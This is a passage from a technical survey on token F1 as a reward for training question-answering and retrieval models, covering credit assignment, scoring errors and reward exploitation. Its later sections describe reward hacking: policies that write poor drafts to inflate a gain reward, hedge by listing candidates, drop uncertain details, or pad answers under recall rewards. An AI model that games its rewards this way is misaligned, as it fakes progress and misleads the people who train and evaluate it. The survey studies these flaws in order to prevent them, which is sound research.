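|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph (facts) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Triples (facts) | 38.0 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| ToG (facts) | 38.3 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| HippoRAG (passages) | 47.5 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| HippoRAG2 (passages) | 48.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |

Training on F1 lowered the test F1 for three of the five methods and raised it for only one. The other rewards did better on every average, but F1 training scored higher in six of the 25 combinations of method and dataset. The comparison doesn't prove that noise was the cause, because the other rewards use information that F1 lacks, either a judge's reading of the triples or a list of the right passages.

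Yet the F1 reward did help DeepRefine modestly. A plausible reason is that DeepRefine makes only a few edits, so the reader gets much the same text in every rollout and is less likely to rephrase its answer. Two graphs built from scratch, by contrast, may differ in every triple. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### When the draft's score cancels out

It is tempting to credit DeepRefine's subtraction instead, since removing the draft's score seems to isolate the effect of the edits. But with GRPO the subtraction does nothing. In DeepRefine's algorithm, the reader answers from the original graph once per question, before the policy produces its 16 rollouts. Call that answer's score *D* and the score after rollout *i*'s edits *F_i*. Then

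$$R_i=F_i-D,\qquad \bar R=\bar F-D,\qquad R_i-\bar R=F_i-\bar F$$

Subtracting a constant leaves the standard deviation unchanged too, so every advantage is the same as under plain F1. A leave-one-out baseline also cancels *D*.

The subtraction does make the training curve easier to read, because a value above zero means the edits help. If the reader sampled a new draft answer for every rollout, however, *D* would vary by chance within the group, and subtracting it would add noise to the comparison.

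### When the policy writes its own draft

The draft's score no longer cancels if each rollout contains its own draft. Suppose four rollouts for one question each contain a draft and a final answer, and the reward is the final answer's F1 minus the draft's F1.

| Draft F1 | Final F1 | Gain | GRPO advantage from final F1 | GRPO advantage from gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
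| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The second rollout ends with the best answer, but the gain reward makes that rollout less likely. The first is reinforced by far the most because its draft was poor. If the update covers the draft as well as the revision, the policy learns to write poor drafts.

F1 makes this especially easy because a draft can score poorly without being wrong. If the reference answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba", an 18-word sentence containing the full name scores 0.2, and cutting it to "President Hifikepunye Pohamba" raises the score to 0.8. The draft already contained the answer, so the policy gained 0.6 just by deleting words. A right-or-wrong reward based on meaning would give both answers the same score.

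*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), an early system that rewarded improvement between attempts, used two models. An agent with fixed weights attempted the task, and a second model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong for the agent to read before its next attempt. Only the second model was trained. Its reward was the change in the agent's score from one attempt to the next, with F1 as the score on HotpotQA. Because the trained model had no control over the first attempt, it couldn't increase its reward by making that attempt worse.

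### How SCoRe credits each attempt

A model that both drafts and revises needs a different safeguard. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to correct their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model a second attempt without telling it whether the first was right. Before training, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

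Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt led to a failure other than deliberately bad drafts. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. Both attempts therefore improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the starting model's behaviour. On MATH, this penalty is ten times as heavy as the ordinary KL penalty. Because the model can't shift its best answer to the first attempt, it has to learn to revise. The penalty also leaves it little room to make its first attempts worse.

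The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ as the two correctness scores, the second attempt earns *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), and Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. Such a large bonus would be dangerous if the first attempt shared in it. Let γ be the fraction of the second attempt's reward that also counts towards the first. The first attempt's credit is then

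$$r_1+\gamma\big[r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)\big]=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

Once γα exceeds 1, a correct first answer lowers the policy's total reward. With γ = 1 and α = 10, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, while two right answers would earn 2. Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0, so that the first attempt earns only *r*₁. The bonus then goes only to the second attempt, which can no longer change *r*₁. Because the same weights produce both attempts, the bonus can still affect first attempts indirectly, but *r*₁ discourages any drift towards bad drafts.

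They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. This fits the formula, because the coefficient on *r*₁ is then 0.2, so the model earns 1.8 for being right twice and 1.6 for a successful correction.

With both stages, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model changed a wrong answer to a correct one on 5.8% of all problems and a correct answer to a wrong one on 1.4%. The improvement between attempts shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

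### Penalties for spoiling a right answer

Newer methods give rewards and penalties for each kind of revision. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found that over 90% of revisions in several models' long reasoning did not change whether the answer was correct. Their method, SCR, trains a model to answer, judge its answer and revise only if the judgement is negative.

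*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) studies how models respond to disagreement. In its method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, decides whether the objection is right and then answers again. The reward includes equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a correct objection.

The total rewards per rollout show how the incentives differ. These totals exclude rewards for correct formatting and the 0.4 that Self-Disagreement gives for a correct ruling.

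| First answer → final answer | SCoRe, both attempts added together | SCR | Self-Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 1, or 0.5 after a needless revision | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 11 | 0.9 | 1, or 2 if the objection was also wrong |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | −0.3, or 0 without a revision | 0, or −0.5 after refusing a correct objection |
| Right → wrong | −9 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three methods, only SCoRe can give a higher total reward for starting with a wrong answer than for starting with a right one, so it must assign credit to each attempt separately. SCR and Self-Disagreement can therefore safely score the rollout as a whole.

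However, SCR's reward values may discourage revision. When the first answer is wrong, a successful revision earns 0.9, a failed one earns −0.3 and leaving the answer alone earns 0. Revising is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. A policy that is poor at revising would earn more by declaring a doubtful answer correct and stopping. Han and colleagues try to prevent this with an earlier training stage that rewards accurate judgement of the first answer.

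On eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, SCR averaged 48.0% with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO. The second stage, which adds the revision reward, contributed 4.1 points to SCR's score. But that stage also rewards the final answer and trains the model on parts of the text that the first stage leaves out, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the penalties.

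Abbasloo and Cheng give more direct evidence that holding on to a right answer needs its own training. When an untrained Qwen3-8B had been right and a challenger was wrong, the model ended on the right answer only 53% of the time. Training for accuracy and training with SCoRe both improved its first answers but barely changed how often it gave in. Against eleven strong challengers, the model trained with Self-Disagreement gave up its right answers less often than these alternatives, by 25 percentage points on average. With Gemma-2 9B the difference was 36 points.

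*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model critique a proposed action and use the critique to revise it, then trains the original policy to produce the revised action directly. This method doesn't reward the gain from revision, so a bad draft brings no extra reward.

None of these methods for drafts can be used with F1 without changes, because they need a clear line between right and wrong answers, which F1 doesn't provide. Changing "Paris" to "Paris, France" lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, so a penalty for any fall in the score would treat this harmless addition as if it had made the answer wrong. A threshold would help, but someone would have to choose it, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept the wrong answer "Wilhelm Wundt".

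### Better facts or closer wording

A refinement step can raise F1 by finding better facts or by bringing the answer closer to the reference's wording. Substring match helps separate these effects, because deleting words from an answer can't make a missing reference appear in it. With the three-billion-parameter base model, AutoRefine beat Search-R1 by 9.3 points on exact match, 11.1 on F1 and 10.1 on substring match. With seven billion parameters, the leads were 4.7, 5.3 and 4.3. Trimming answers more would, by itself, have given AutoRefine a much smaller lead on substring match than on the other two metrics.

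The search results also suggest that AutoRefine's advantage doesn't come only from trimming answers, which can't change what a search returns. On multi-hop questions, over half of its searches returned documents containing the reference, 10 to 15 percentage points more than its rivals' searches. Substring match is an imperfect measure, though, because it counts a switch from "JFK" to "John F. Kennedy" as a new correct answer. Search-R1 is also an imperfect baseline, because training on exact match had already pushed it towards bare answers. Measuring how much AutoRefine's own training trimmed its answers would require comparing them before and after training.

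DeepRefine's policy can change the names that the reader copies, though it doesn't write the answers and so can't shorten them directly. In one case it added the film director Ray Taylor's dates of birth and death to his name, which would lower F1 if the reader gave the whole entry as its answer. Renaming could also bring an entry closer to the reference.

Huang and colleagues also built a test of 501 deliberately damaged graphs. Each graph supported a nearly perfect answer before the damage and a poor one after it. The trained policies repaired all three kinds of damage better than the untrained model. The recovery must largely reflect restored facts when the damage was missing or false triples. The third kind, redundancy, included replacing names with aliases. The untrained model recovered about 0.6% on redundancy and the trained policies about 6%, but part of that improvement may come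 from wording closer to the reference answer.

AutoGraph-R1 provides clearer evidence because it measured the share of supporting passages that the retriever found. Training on F1 did not teach the model to build a better index, as this share fell from 75.3% to 75.1% with HippoRAG and from 76.7% to 75.9% with HippoRAG2. The passage-based reward raised the shares to 77.2% and 78.6%, respectively.

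There is little direct evidence on using F1 to train a model to revise its own short answers. SCoRe, SCR and Self-Disagreement all use right-or-wrong rewards, and the first two train on problems where wording matters little. AutoRefine trains a model to write notes, but the model gives only one final answer. Retroformer trains the model that comments on the answers, not the one that writes them. A useful experiment would compare three rewards on the same model: final F1, the gain in F1 from draft to final answer, and a separate F1 for each attempt. It would record the length and substring match of drafts and final answers. If the gain reward made drafts longer but the final answers did not contain the reference more often, the model would have learned to pad its drafts and then trim them.

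## Where F1 misjudges an answer

F1 gives "Wilhelm Wundt" a score of 0.5 when the right answer is "Maximilian Wundt", because one of the two words matches and F1 doesn't account for which word identifies the man. A wrong answer that receives reward is a false positive, and a right answer that receives none is a false negative. Since F1 is a fraction, many errors fall in between, with a right answer receiving too little reward or a wrong one too much. All of these errors occur when F1 scores a fixed answer, before a model can learn to exploit them in training.

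### Wrong answers that score well

Wan and colleagues compared F1 scores with the judgments of a model judge, Gemini Flash, on 1,176 question-answer pairs. They give examples of disagreement and no error rates, so their analysis shows what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common they are.

Many of the false positives are near misses in dates and names. For a composer born on "2 June 1943", the answer "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67. A director's birthday with the year 1909 instead of 1911 gets the same score, and so does "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for the illustrator Lauren McGraw Wagner. In each case two of the three words match. If the answer and the reference both have *n* words and one word is wrong, then

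$$F_1=\frac{2(n-1)}{2n}=1-\frac{1}{n}$$

F1 penalizes a wrong word less when the reference is longer, even if that word makes the whole answer wrong. A wrong one-word answer scores 0, but a five-word answer that gets one word of the reference wrong still scores 0.8.

F1 also ignores word order, which matters most in mathematics. One reference answer was 2ℤ, the set of even integers. The model answered ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, and scored 1 even though this is a different object. A polynomial with its coefficients missing scored 0.82.

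Negation causes a similar problem. In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a search agent whose reward first checks whether the reference appears as a phrase in the answer. That check would accept "That statement is not true" for the reference "true", so they removed yes/no and true/false questions from their training data. F1 would give this wrong answer 0.33, but would give 0 to "correct", which means the same as the reference.

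### Right answers that score zero

Wan and colleagues also list twelve answers that the judge accepted but that received an F1 score of 0. Some of these zeros depend on how the program computes F1. For example, they report a score of 0 for "56,000" against the reference "56000", although their written definition removes punctuation, which would make the two match exactly.

The perfect score for ℤ₂ suggests why. In LaTeX, the code mathematicians use for typesetting, the two expressions are `2\mathbb{Z}` and `\mathbb{Z}_2`. If the program replaces each punctuation mark with a space, both become the words "2", "mathbb" and "z", and F1 is 1. The same rule splits "56,000" into "56" and "000", neither of which matches "56000". The usual SQuAD clean-up deletes punctuation instead, producing "2mathbbz" and "mathbbz2", which don't match.

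The table compares the reported scores with those from the usual clean-up, and adds a change that would help in each case.

| Reference | Answer | Reported F1 | F1 with the usual clean-up | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56000 | 56,000 | 0 | 1 | None needed |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 | 0.5 | Convert units to one form |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 | Convert number words to digits |
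| TC⁰ | TC0 | 0 | 0 | Convert superscripts |
| eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | 0 | 0 | Ignore spaces |
| akele | Akela | 0 | 0 | Allow one wrong letter |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | 0 | 0 | Reduce words to their stems |
| a commercial | Through advertisements | 0 | 0 | No clean-up rule |
| 2ℤ | ℤ₂ | 1 | 0 | None needed |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Compare dates as a whole |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 | 0.67 | Compare names as a whole |

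After the usual clean-up, two of the twelve answers that scored zero get a perfect score, including "2,732" for "2732", and "1,472 kilometres" rises to 0.5. The other nine stay at zero.

### What better clean-up can fix

Errors involving numbers, units and special characters are the easiest to repair, because the two written forms mean the same thing whatever the question is. A program can convert "second" to "2" with a short list of rules. Punctuation needs different rules for different marks, since a program should delete the comma in "56,000" but keep the hyphen in answers like "jet-black".

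Other fixes create new errors. "Akele" and "Akela" differ by one letter, as do "Lauren" and "Laurel". A rule that allows one wrong letter would accept both the misspelling of the wolf's name and the name of the wrong illustrator. Requiring the whole name to match would reject "Laurel McGraw Wagner", but it would also reject "J. F. Kennedy" for "John F. Kennedy". Ignoring spaces would fix "eddieredmayne", but the metric could then no longer give partial credit for matching individual words.

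Reducing words to their stems would raise the score for "Trojans" from 0 to 0.67. Another of the twelve answers, "Boycott" for "their nations boycotted games", would rise to 0.4. But no spelling rule would match "commercial" with "advertisements". A list of synonyms might, but whether two words are interchangeable often depends on the question.

Some of the errors come from the dataset, such as "Akele" and "eddieredmayne", and the judge's verdicts are sometimes debatable. When asked who makes decisions in an autocracy, a model answered "Autocrat". The judge accepted this as equivalent to the reference answer, "one person", although it does little more than repeat the question.

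### How F1 compares with human judgement

Four studies asked people to judge answers and checked automatic scores against them.

- Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions. The systems copied their answers from a passage, and the raters saw only answers that matched no reference exactly. The raters had to decide whether an answer gave at least the same information as the reference, without anything misleading or superfluous. They accepted 55% of the pairs.
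- Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged 1,490 answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. The two annotators could search the web and did not know which answers were references. A third settled the 202 disagreements.
- Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, judged 1,288 answers that eight openly available language models gave to 161 questions. They had started with 200 questions but dropped 39 because the reference was wrong.
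- Jiang and colleagues had three graduate students judge 1,000 answers. They tested exact match and their own score, which asks a model judge whenever the phrase check fails, but not F1.

The studies used different measures, so the table is best read across each row.

| Study | Measure | Exact match | Token F1 | Model-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Agreement with raters | 54.7% | 76.0% | 89.7% |
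| Kamalloo and colleagues | Correlation with the human ranking of systems | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | Correlation with human verdicts | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Share of human-approved answers recognised | 15.8% | not tested | 96.4% |

F1 judges answers better than exact match in all three studies that compared them, and a model judges them much better than F1. The exact-match figure from Bulian and colleagues is low by design, because their set contains only pairs that exact match rejects. The 96.4% from Jiang and colleagues covers only answers that people approved, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers their score would accept.

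How closely F1 matches human judgment depends heavily on how the systems write their answers. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the models reasoned before answering and often replied in sentences. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had an F1 of 26.1, while the judge that agreed best with humans accepted 84.6% of its answers. A search agent that puts only a short phrase between answer tags should lose far less F1 because of its wording. The results therefore show more about how F1 misjudges an untrained model's loose wording than about how it misjudges a trained agent's answers.

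Wordy answers also affect the ranking of systems. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 64 example questions with answers but no search tool. Its F1 was 50.5, slightly below the 52.3 of DPR, an older system that copies answers from retrieved passages. The annotators accepted 75.8% of InstructGPT's answers, the highest share of any system, and 58.8% of DPR's, the lowest. So F1's flaws don't affect all systems equally when some give wordier answers than others.

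*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found similar reversals for a string-matching score on Natural Questions, where the system that humans ranked third of five scored lowest. On TriviaQA, the score and the humans ranked the five systems in the same order, possibly because TriviaQA accepts many aliases for each answer.

Extra references help F1 judge answers more accurately, but a training question with only one reference gets none of this benefit. Bulian and colleagues scored Luke, one of the best SQuAD systems at the time, against a single reference per question and got an F1 of 87.3. Using all the references, about three per question, raised it to 95.0, close to the 96.8% that human raters gave.

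Even with more references, some correct answers will be missing. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. About half meant the same as a reference in different words. Another 21% answered questions with many valid answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference. In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. F1 would give many of these answers partial credit, but it gives zero to "Camping World Stadium" when the reference is "Orlando, Florida", although both say where a football game took place.

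### Why no cut-off separates right from wrong

Counting an answer as right if its F1 exceeds some threshold could reduce these errors. Ho and colleagues tried six thresholds. The correlation with human verdicts was 0.45 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.8. Even the best of these was well below the 0.65 of the weakest model judge they tested. Bulian and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on their training data, which raised agreement with raters from 76.0% to 82.9% but still left F1 wrong about one pair in six.

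The reason is that right and wrong answers can have the same score:

| Token F1 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" | "O notation" for "Big O notation" |
| 0.67 | "Paris, France" for "Paris" | "rain" for "infrequent rain" |
| 0.5 | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" | "Wilhelm Wundt" for "Maximilian Wundt" |
| 0 | "Napoleon" for "Napoleon's" | "Lyon" for "Paris" |

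Dropping "teachers" does no harm because the question was about what types of teachers were retiring. The word would have mattered if the question had been about schools. Dropping "infrequent" reverses the meaning because the question was about the typical weather in Southern California.

F1 depends only on the length of the answer, the length of the reference and the number of words they share. For both answers in the first row, these numbers are 2, 3 and 2. Any other formula that uses only these numbers, such as one that gives recall more weight than precision, would also score the two answers equally.

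"Paris, France" adds a word to the reference, while "rain" leaves one out. F1 treats the two changes as equivalent because swapping the answer and the reference doesn't alter the score. Bulian and colleagues argue that a good measure should be asymmetric, because an answer that adds relevant detail may improve on the reference, while one that omits relevant detail should lose credit. But a score that always favours additions would reward padding, so an asymmetric measure would still need a way to identify which words are relevant.

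Bulian and colleagues also tested how much of the problem comes from ignoring the question. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the human ratings to decide whether two answers are equivalent. On answers from one system, F1 with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with the raters 77.3% of the time. The trained matcher agreed 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers and 90.7% when also given the question. At least for short answers copied from a passage, then, most of the improvement came from knowing something about the words, for example that "infrequent" changes the meaning of "rain", and little came from seeing the question.

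### What scoring errors do to learning

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*. Let *m*₁ be the average score of its right answers and *m*₀ the average score of its wrong ones. If those averages stay fixed, the expected reward and its slope are

$$J=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=m_1-m_0$$

If the score is always accurate, the slope is 1. A right-or-wrong score with a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b* has *m*₁ = 1 − *b* and *m*₀ = *a*, so the slope is 1 − *a* − *b*. Both kinds of error weaken the incentive to answer correctly, and they reverse it if *a* + *b* is more than 1.

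If every right answer gets the same score and every wrong answer gets the same lower score, a small gap between the two need not matter much under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap. The harm comes when scores differ among right answers or among wrong ones, because the update then favours some wordings over others.

Suppose a question asks which side the god Ares took in the Trojan War, and the reference answer is "the Trojan side". Of five rollouts, three answer "Trojans", one answers "the Greek side" and one answers "Athena". The three right answers score 0, while "the Greek side" scores 0.5 because it shares the word "side" with the reference. GRPO then gives "the Greek side" an advantage of 2 and each right answer an advantage of −0.5. The false negatives and the false positive reverse the training signal, so the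 update makes "the Greek side" more likely and "Trojans" less likely.

If the last rollout is "the Trojan side" instead of "Athena", it scores 1 and gets an advantage of 1.75, so training now reinforces a correct answer. But the wrong answer "the Greek side" still gets an advantage of 0.5 because it matches the expected format, while "Trojans", which is correct but in a different format, gets −0.75.

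F1 always gives the same answer the same score, so sampling more rollouts would not remove this error. Random scoring mistakes would tend to cancel out over many attempts at the same question, but F1's mistakes repeat and can cancel only across questions. A misspelt reference like "akele" probably has little effect on the policy, because few other questions share the fault. A bias that recurs throughout a dataset, such as giving most of the credit for a date with one wrong part, affects many updates in the same way.

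The effect of such errors on training is easier to see in mathematics, where a program can check which rewards were wrong. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies majority voting, which uses no reference answers and rewards whichever answer a model gives most often. In its example, 18 of 32 responses share one wrong answer, ten are right and four give other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards the 18, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.88 and each right answer −1.13, and the wrong majority tends to grow.

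In one training run on the MATH500 benchmark, about 94% of rewards were correct at both the start and the end. False positives made up 82% of the errors in the final part of the run. Shen and colleagues then trained a second model on problems with known answers to check the majority answer, and used its output to correct the rewards. On the same set of 92,160 responses, this cut wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. False positives fell by 73%, but false negatives rose.

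The corrected rewards produced better models in all nine set-ups that they tested, which covered seven combinations of model and task, two of them with two different checkers. Two of the nine show how much the gains varied:

| Policy and task, both with a four-billion-parameter checker | Correct rewards, majority vote | Correct rewards, after correction | Share of the gap to true rewards closed |
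|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 74.8% | 89.2% | 38.5% |

The last column compares the policy's final accuracy with that of a policy trained on the true answers. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%. On MATH500, raising the share of correct rewards by less than one percentage point closed two thirds of the gap between the two policies, though that gap was only about 1.3 points. The share of correct rewards is therefore a poor measure of how much reward errors reduce accuracy. The policies improved even as false negatives rose, which suggests that removing false positives can be worthwhile even if some right answers lose their rewards.

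Majority voting is a harsher case than F1 in one respect, because its target comes from the policy's own answers and a mistake can therefore reinforce itself. With F1, the reference answer stays fixed during training. F1 also gives its top score to the reference's wording, so its false positives should do the most damage when the policy never produces that wording, as in the earlier date example.

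## Raising F1 without answering better

During training, a policy can learn to raise F1 without gaining any knowledge. The simplest way is to trim extra words from its answers. A more harmful way is to hedge when uncertain, by listing several candidates or leaving out the uncertain part instead of committing to one answer.

Simple algebra shows that F1 rewards hedging, but there is much less evidence that models trained on F1 hedge. The clearest reports of hedging come from models trained on recall alone, which does not penalize extra words.

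### Listing candidates

Suppose a question has a one-word answer and the policy has several candidates in mind, each with some probability of being right. It lists *k* of them, with total probability *M*. If the reference is on the list, one of *k* words matches and F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). If not, F1 is 0. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1]=\frac{2M}{k+1}$$

Adding another candidate with probability *p* changes this to 2(*M* + *p*)/(*k* + 2), which is higher whenever

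$$p>\frac{M}{k+1}$$

Adding a second candidate therefore raises the expected F1 if that candidate is more than half as likely as the first. If the policy gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 40%, answering "Paris" earns 0.6 on average and "Paris, Lyon" earns 0.67. At 70% and 30%, "Paris" alone is better, earning 0.7 on average while "Paris, Lyon" still earns 0.67.

When *n* candidates are equally likely, adding each one to the answer raises the expected score, so listing them all is best. This scores 2/(*n* + 1), compared with an expected 1/*n* for picking one. The table shows the expected reward for four equally likely cities under different scoring rules.

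| Cities listed | Exact match | Token F1 | Recall or substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Under exact match, a list always scores 0, so the policy does best by giving only its most likely candidate. Under recall or substring match, extra candidates don't lower the score, and a long enough list is sure to succeed. F1 falls in between. For one-word answers, listing can add at most 1/6 to the expected F1 of the best single guess, and it adds nothing once the policy's confidence in one candidate exceeds two thirds. So the incentive to list candidates disappears on questions the policy learns to answer confidently.

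The same formula applies to longer answers if the candidates have equal lengths and share no words. For example, a list of two people's full names scores 0.67 if one of them is right. Joining words reduce the gain. "Paris or Lyon" has three words and scores 0.5 if either city is right. Guessing one of two equally likely cities also scores 0.5 on average, so the policy gains only if it drops the "or".

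GRPO would reinforce such a list if the policy ever produced one. Suppose two of five rollouts answer "Paris", two answer "Lyon" and one answers "Paris, Lyon", and the two cities are equally likely to be right. The rollouts with the right city get an advantage of 1.03, those with the wrong city get −1.18, and the list gets 0.29 either way. Over many such questions, a single guess averages −0.07 and a list averages 0.29, so the update favours lists, even though a correct single answer gets the highest advantage on each question.

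### The general rule

Listing whole candidates is a special case of a rule about individual words. Suppose the length of the reference, |*r*|, is known and the answer has |*a*| different words, of which *O* are expected to match. Expected F1 is then 2*O*/(|*a*| + |*r*|). Adding a word that has probability *q* of being in the reference raises it if

$$q>\frac{O}{|a|+|r|}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[F_1]}{2}$$

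The policy should include a word if its probability is more than half the expected F1 without it.

This result comes from work on classifiers, where F1 scores the set of items a classifier selects. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by selecting every item whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold with calculus. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that when the true probabilities are known, applying some fixed cut-off to them gives an optimal classifier.

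Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold for including a word can't exceed 0.5. A word that is more likely than not to be in the reference is therefore always worth including, and on a hard question even an unlikely word may be. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1, which should be selected if it is the most likely item in its batch. But if the batch also contains many items with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold rises to about 1/3, which excludes the 0.1 item.

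Lipton and colleagues also proved that a classifier that cannot tell items apart should select all of them, just as a policy with *n* equally likely candidates should list them all. They tested the consequences by assigning subject labels to medical articles from a set of 26,853 labels. If a classifier loses the features that identify a rare label, maximising the average F1 across labels makes it predict that label frequently, which they call "far from desirable".

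The rule is only approximate when the possible references differ in length, because a matching word counts for more against a short reference than against a long one. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (2013) notes that the general problem has no closed-form solution and gives an algorithm that finds the best selection for any probability distribution. A policy doesn't need to solve the problem explicitly, because training reinforces whichever answers score well.

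### A date with an uncertain day

Partial credit changes the calculation when the policy can predict some words of the answer with certainty. For the composer born on "2 June 1943", it might be able to predict the month and year but not the day. The table gives the expected F1 of four answers when two days (the 2nd and 3rd) or three days (the 2nd, 3rd and 4th) are equally likely.

| Answer | Two possible days | Three possible days |
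|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | 0.833 | 0.778 |
| 2, 3 June 1943 | 0.857 | 0.762 |
| 2 or 3 June 1943 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| June 1943 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When there are two possible days, the answer with the highest expected F1 names both. After normalisation it becomes "2 3 june 1943", and three of its four words match whichever day is right. When there are three possible days, the answer with the highest expected F1 leaves out the day. Neither answer can match the correct date exactly, though a full date with a single day could.

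These results follow from the half-F1 rule. "June 1943" scores 0.8 against a full date, so adding a day raises expected F1 only if that day is more than 40% likely to be correct. If the choice is between two days, giving both is better than giving one only if they are nearly equally likely, with the less likely day above 43%. The corresponding threshold for one-word answers was 33%. It is higher for dates because the month and year already give the answer a high score.

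A policy seems more likely to learn to leave out the day than to name two days. "June 1943" is ordinary English, and a model will sometimes write it without being rewarded for it. Few people would write "2, 3 June 1943", and the more natural "2 or 3 June 1943" scores lower on average than guessing one day. A search agent might still learn to name both days, because it can read two web pages that disagree and copy a date from each.

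A reader might prefer "June 1943" to a guess at the day, and it is the more honest answer when the model can't reliably give the day. But the question asked for a date of birth, and a policy that drops the day whenever its chance of being right is below 40% will sometimes leave out a day that would have been correct.

### Padding and lists under a recall reward

The clearest case of a model learning to list candidate answers is in *MASKSEARCH* (2025). Wu, Guan and colleagues trained search agents first to fill in missing words in Wikipedia passages and then to answer questions. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared three answer rewards: recall, recall with a length penalty, and a right-or-wrong grade from a judge model.

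Under plain recall, the model added a lot of irrelevant information to its answers, which became much longer. Wu and colleagues then introduced the length penalty:

$$\text{reward}=\text{recall}-0.2\,\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{|a|}{8|r|},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

The answers became much shorter, but the model still exploited the reward by listing candidates within the limit, partly because the penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. For a one-word reference, the model can list eight cities without a penalty. If one of them is right, the list receives the full reward, whereas F1 would give it 0.22. Each doubling in length beyond that point lowers the reward by 0.2, up to a maximum reduction of 0.8. An answer of any length that contains the whole reference therefore still receives at least 0.2, while a short wrong answer receives nothing.

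The model trained on the judge's reward scored 34.71 points higher in a judge's evaluation than the one trained on plain recall, and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with the length penalty. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model appears to have supplied both the reward and the evaluation, which would favour the model trained on it, so the gaps might be smaller with an independent judge. But the growth in answer length under plain recall doesn't depend on any judge, and it matches what the arithmetic predicts.

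Despite this finding, Wu and colleagues report their main results using recall. That makes comparisons between their systems less certain, because a wordier system would score higher even if its answers were no better.

They did not test F1 as a reward, but Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it directly with recall on a different task in *One Policy Is Enough*. Dariani's team trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. The reward compared the model's tool calls with a reference list, as token F1 does with words. Each run trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps, with no supervised training beforehand.

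| Reward | Tool calls per question (reference average 3.15) | Repeated calls | Attempts that ran out of budget without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
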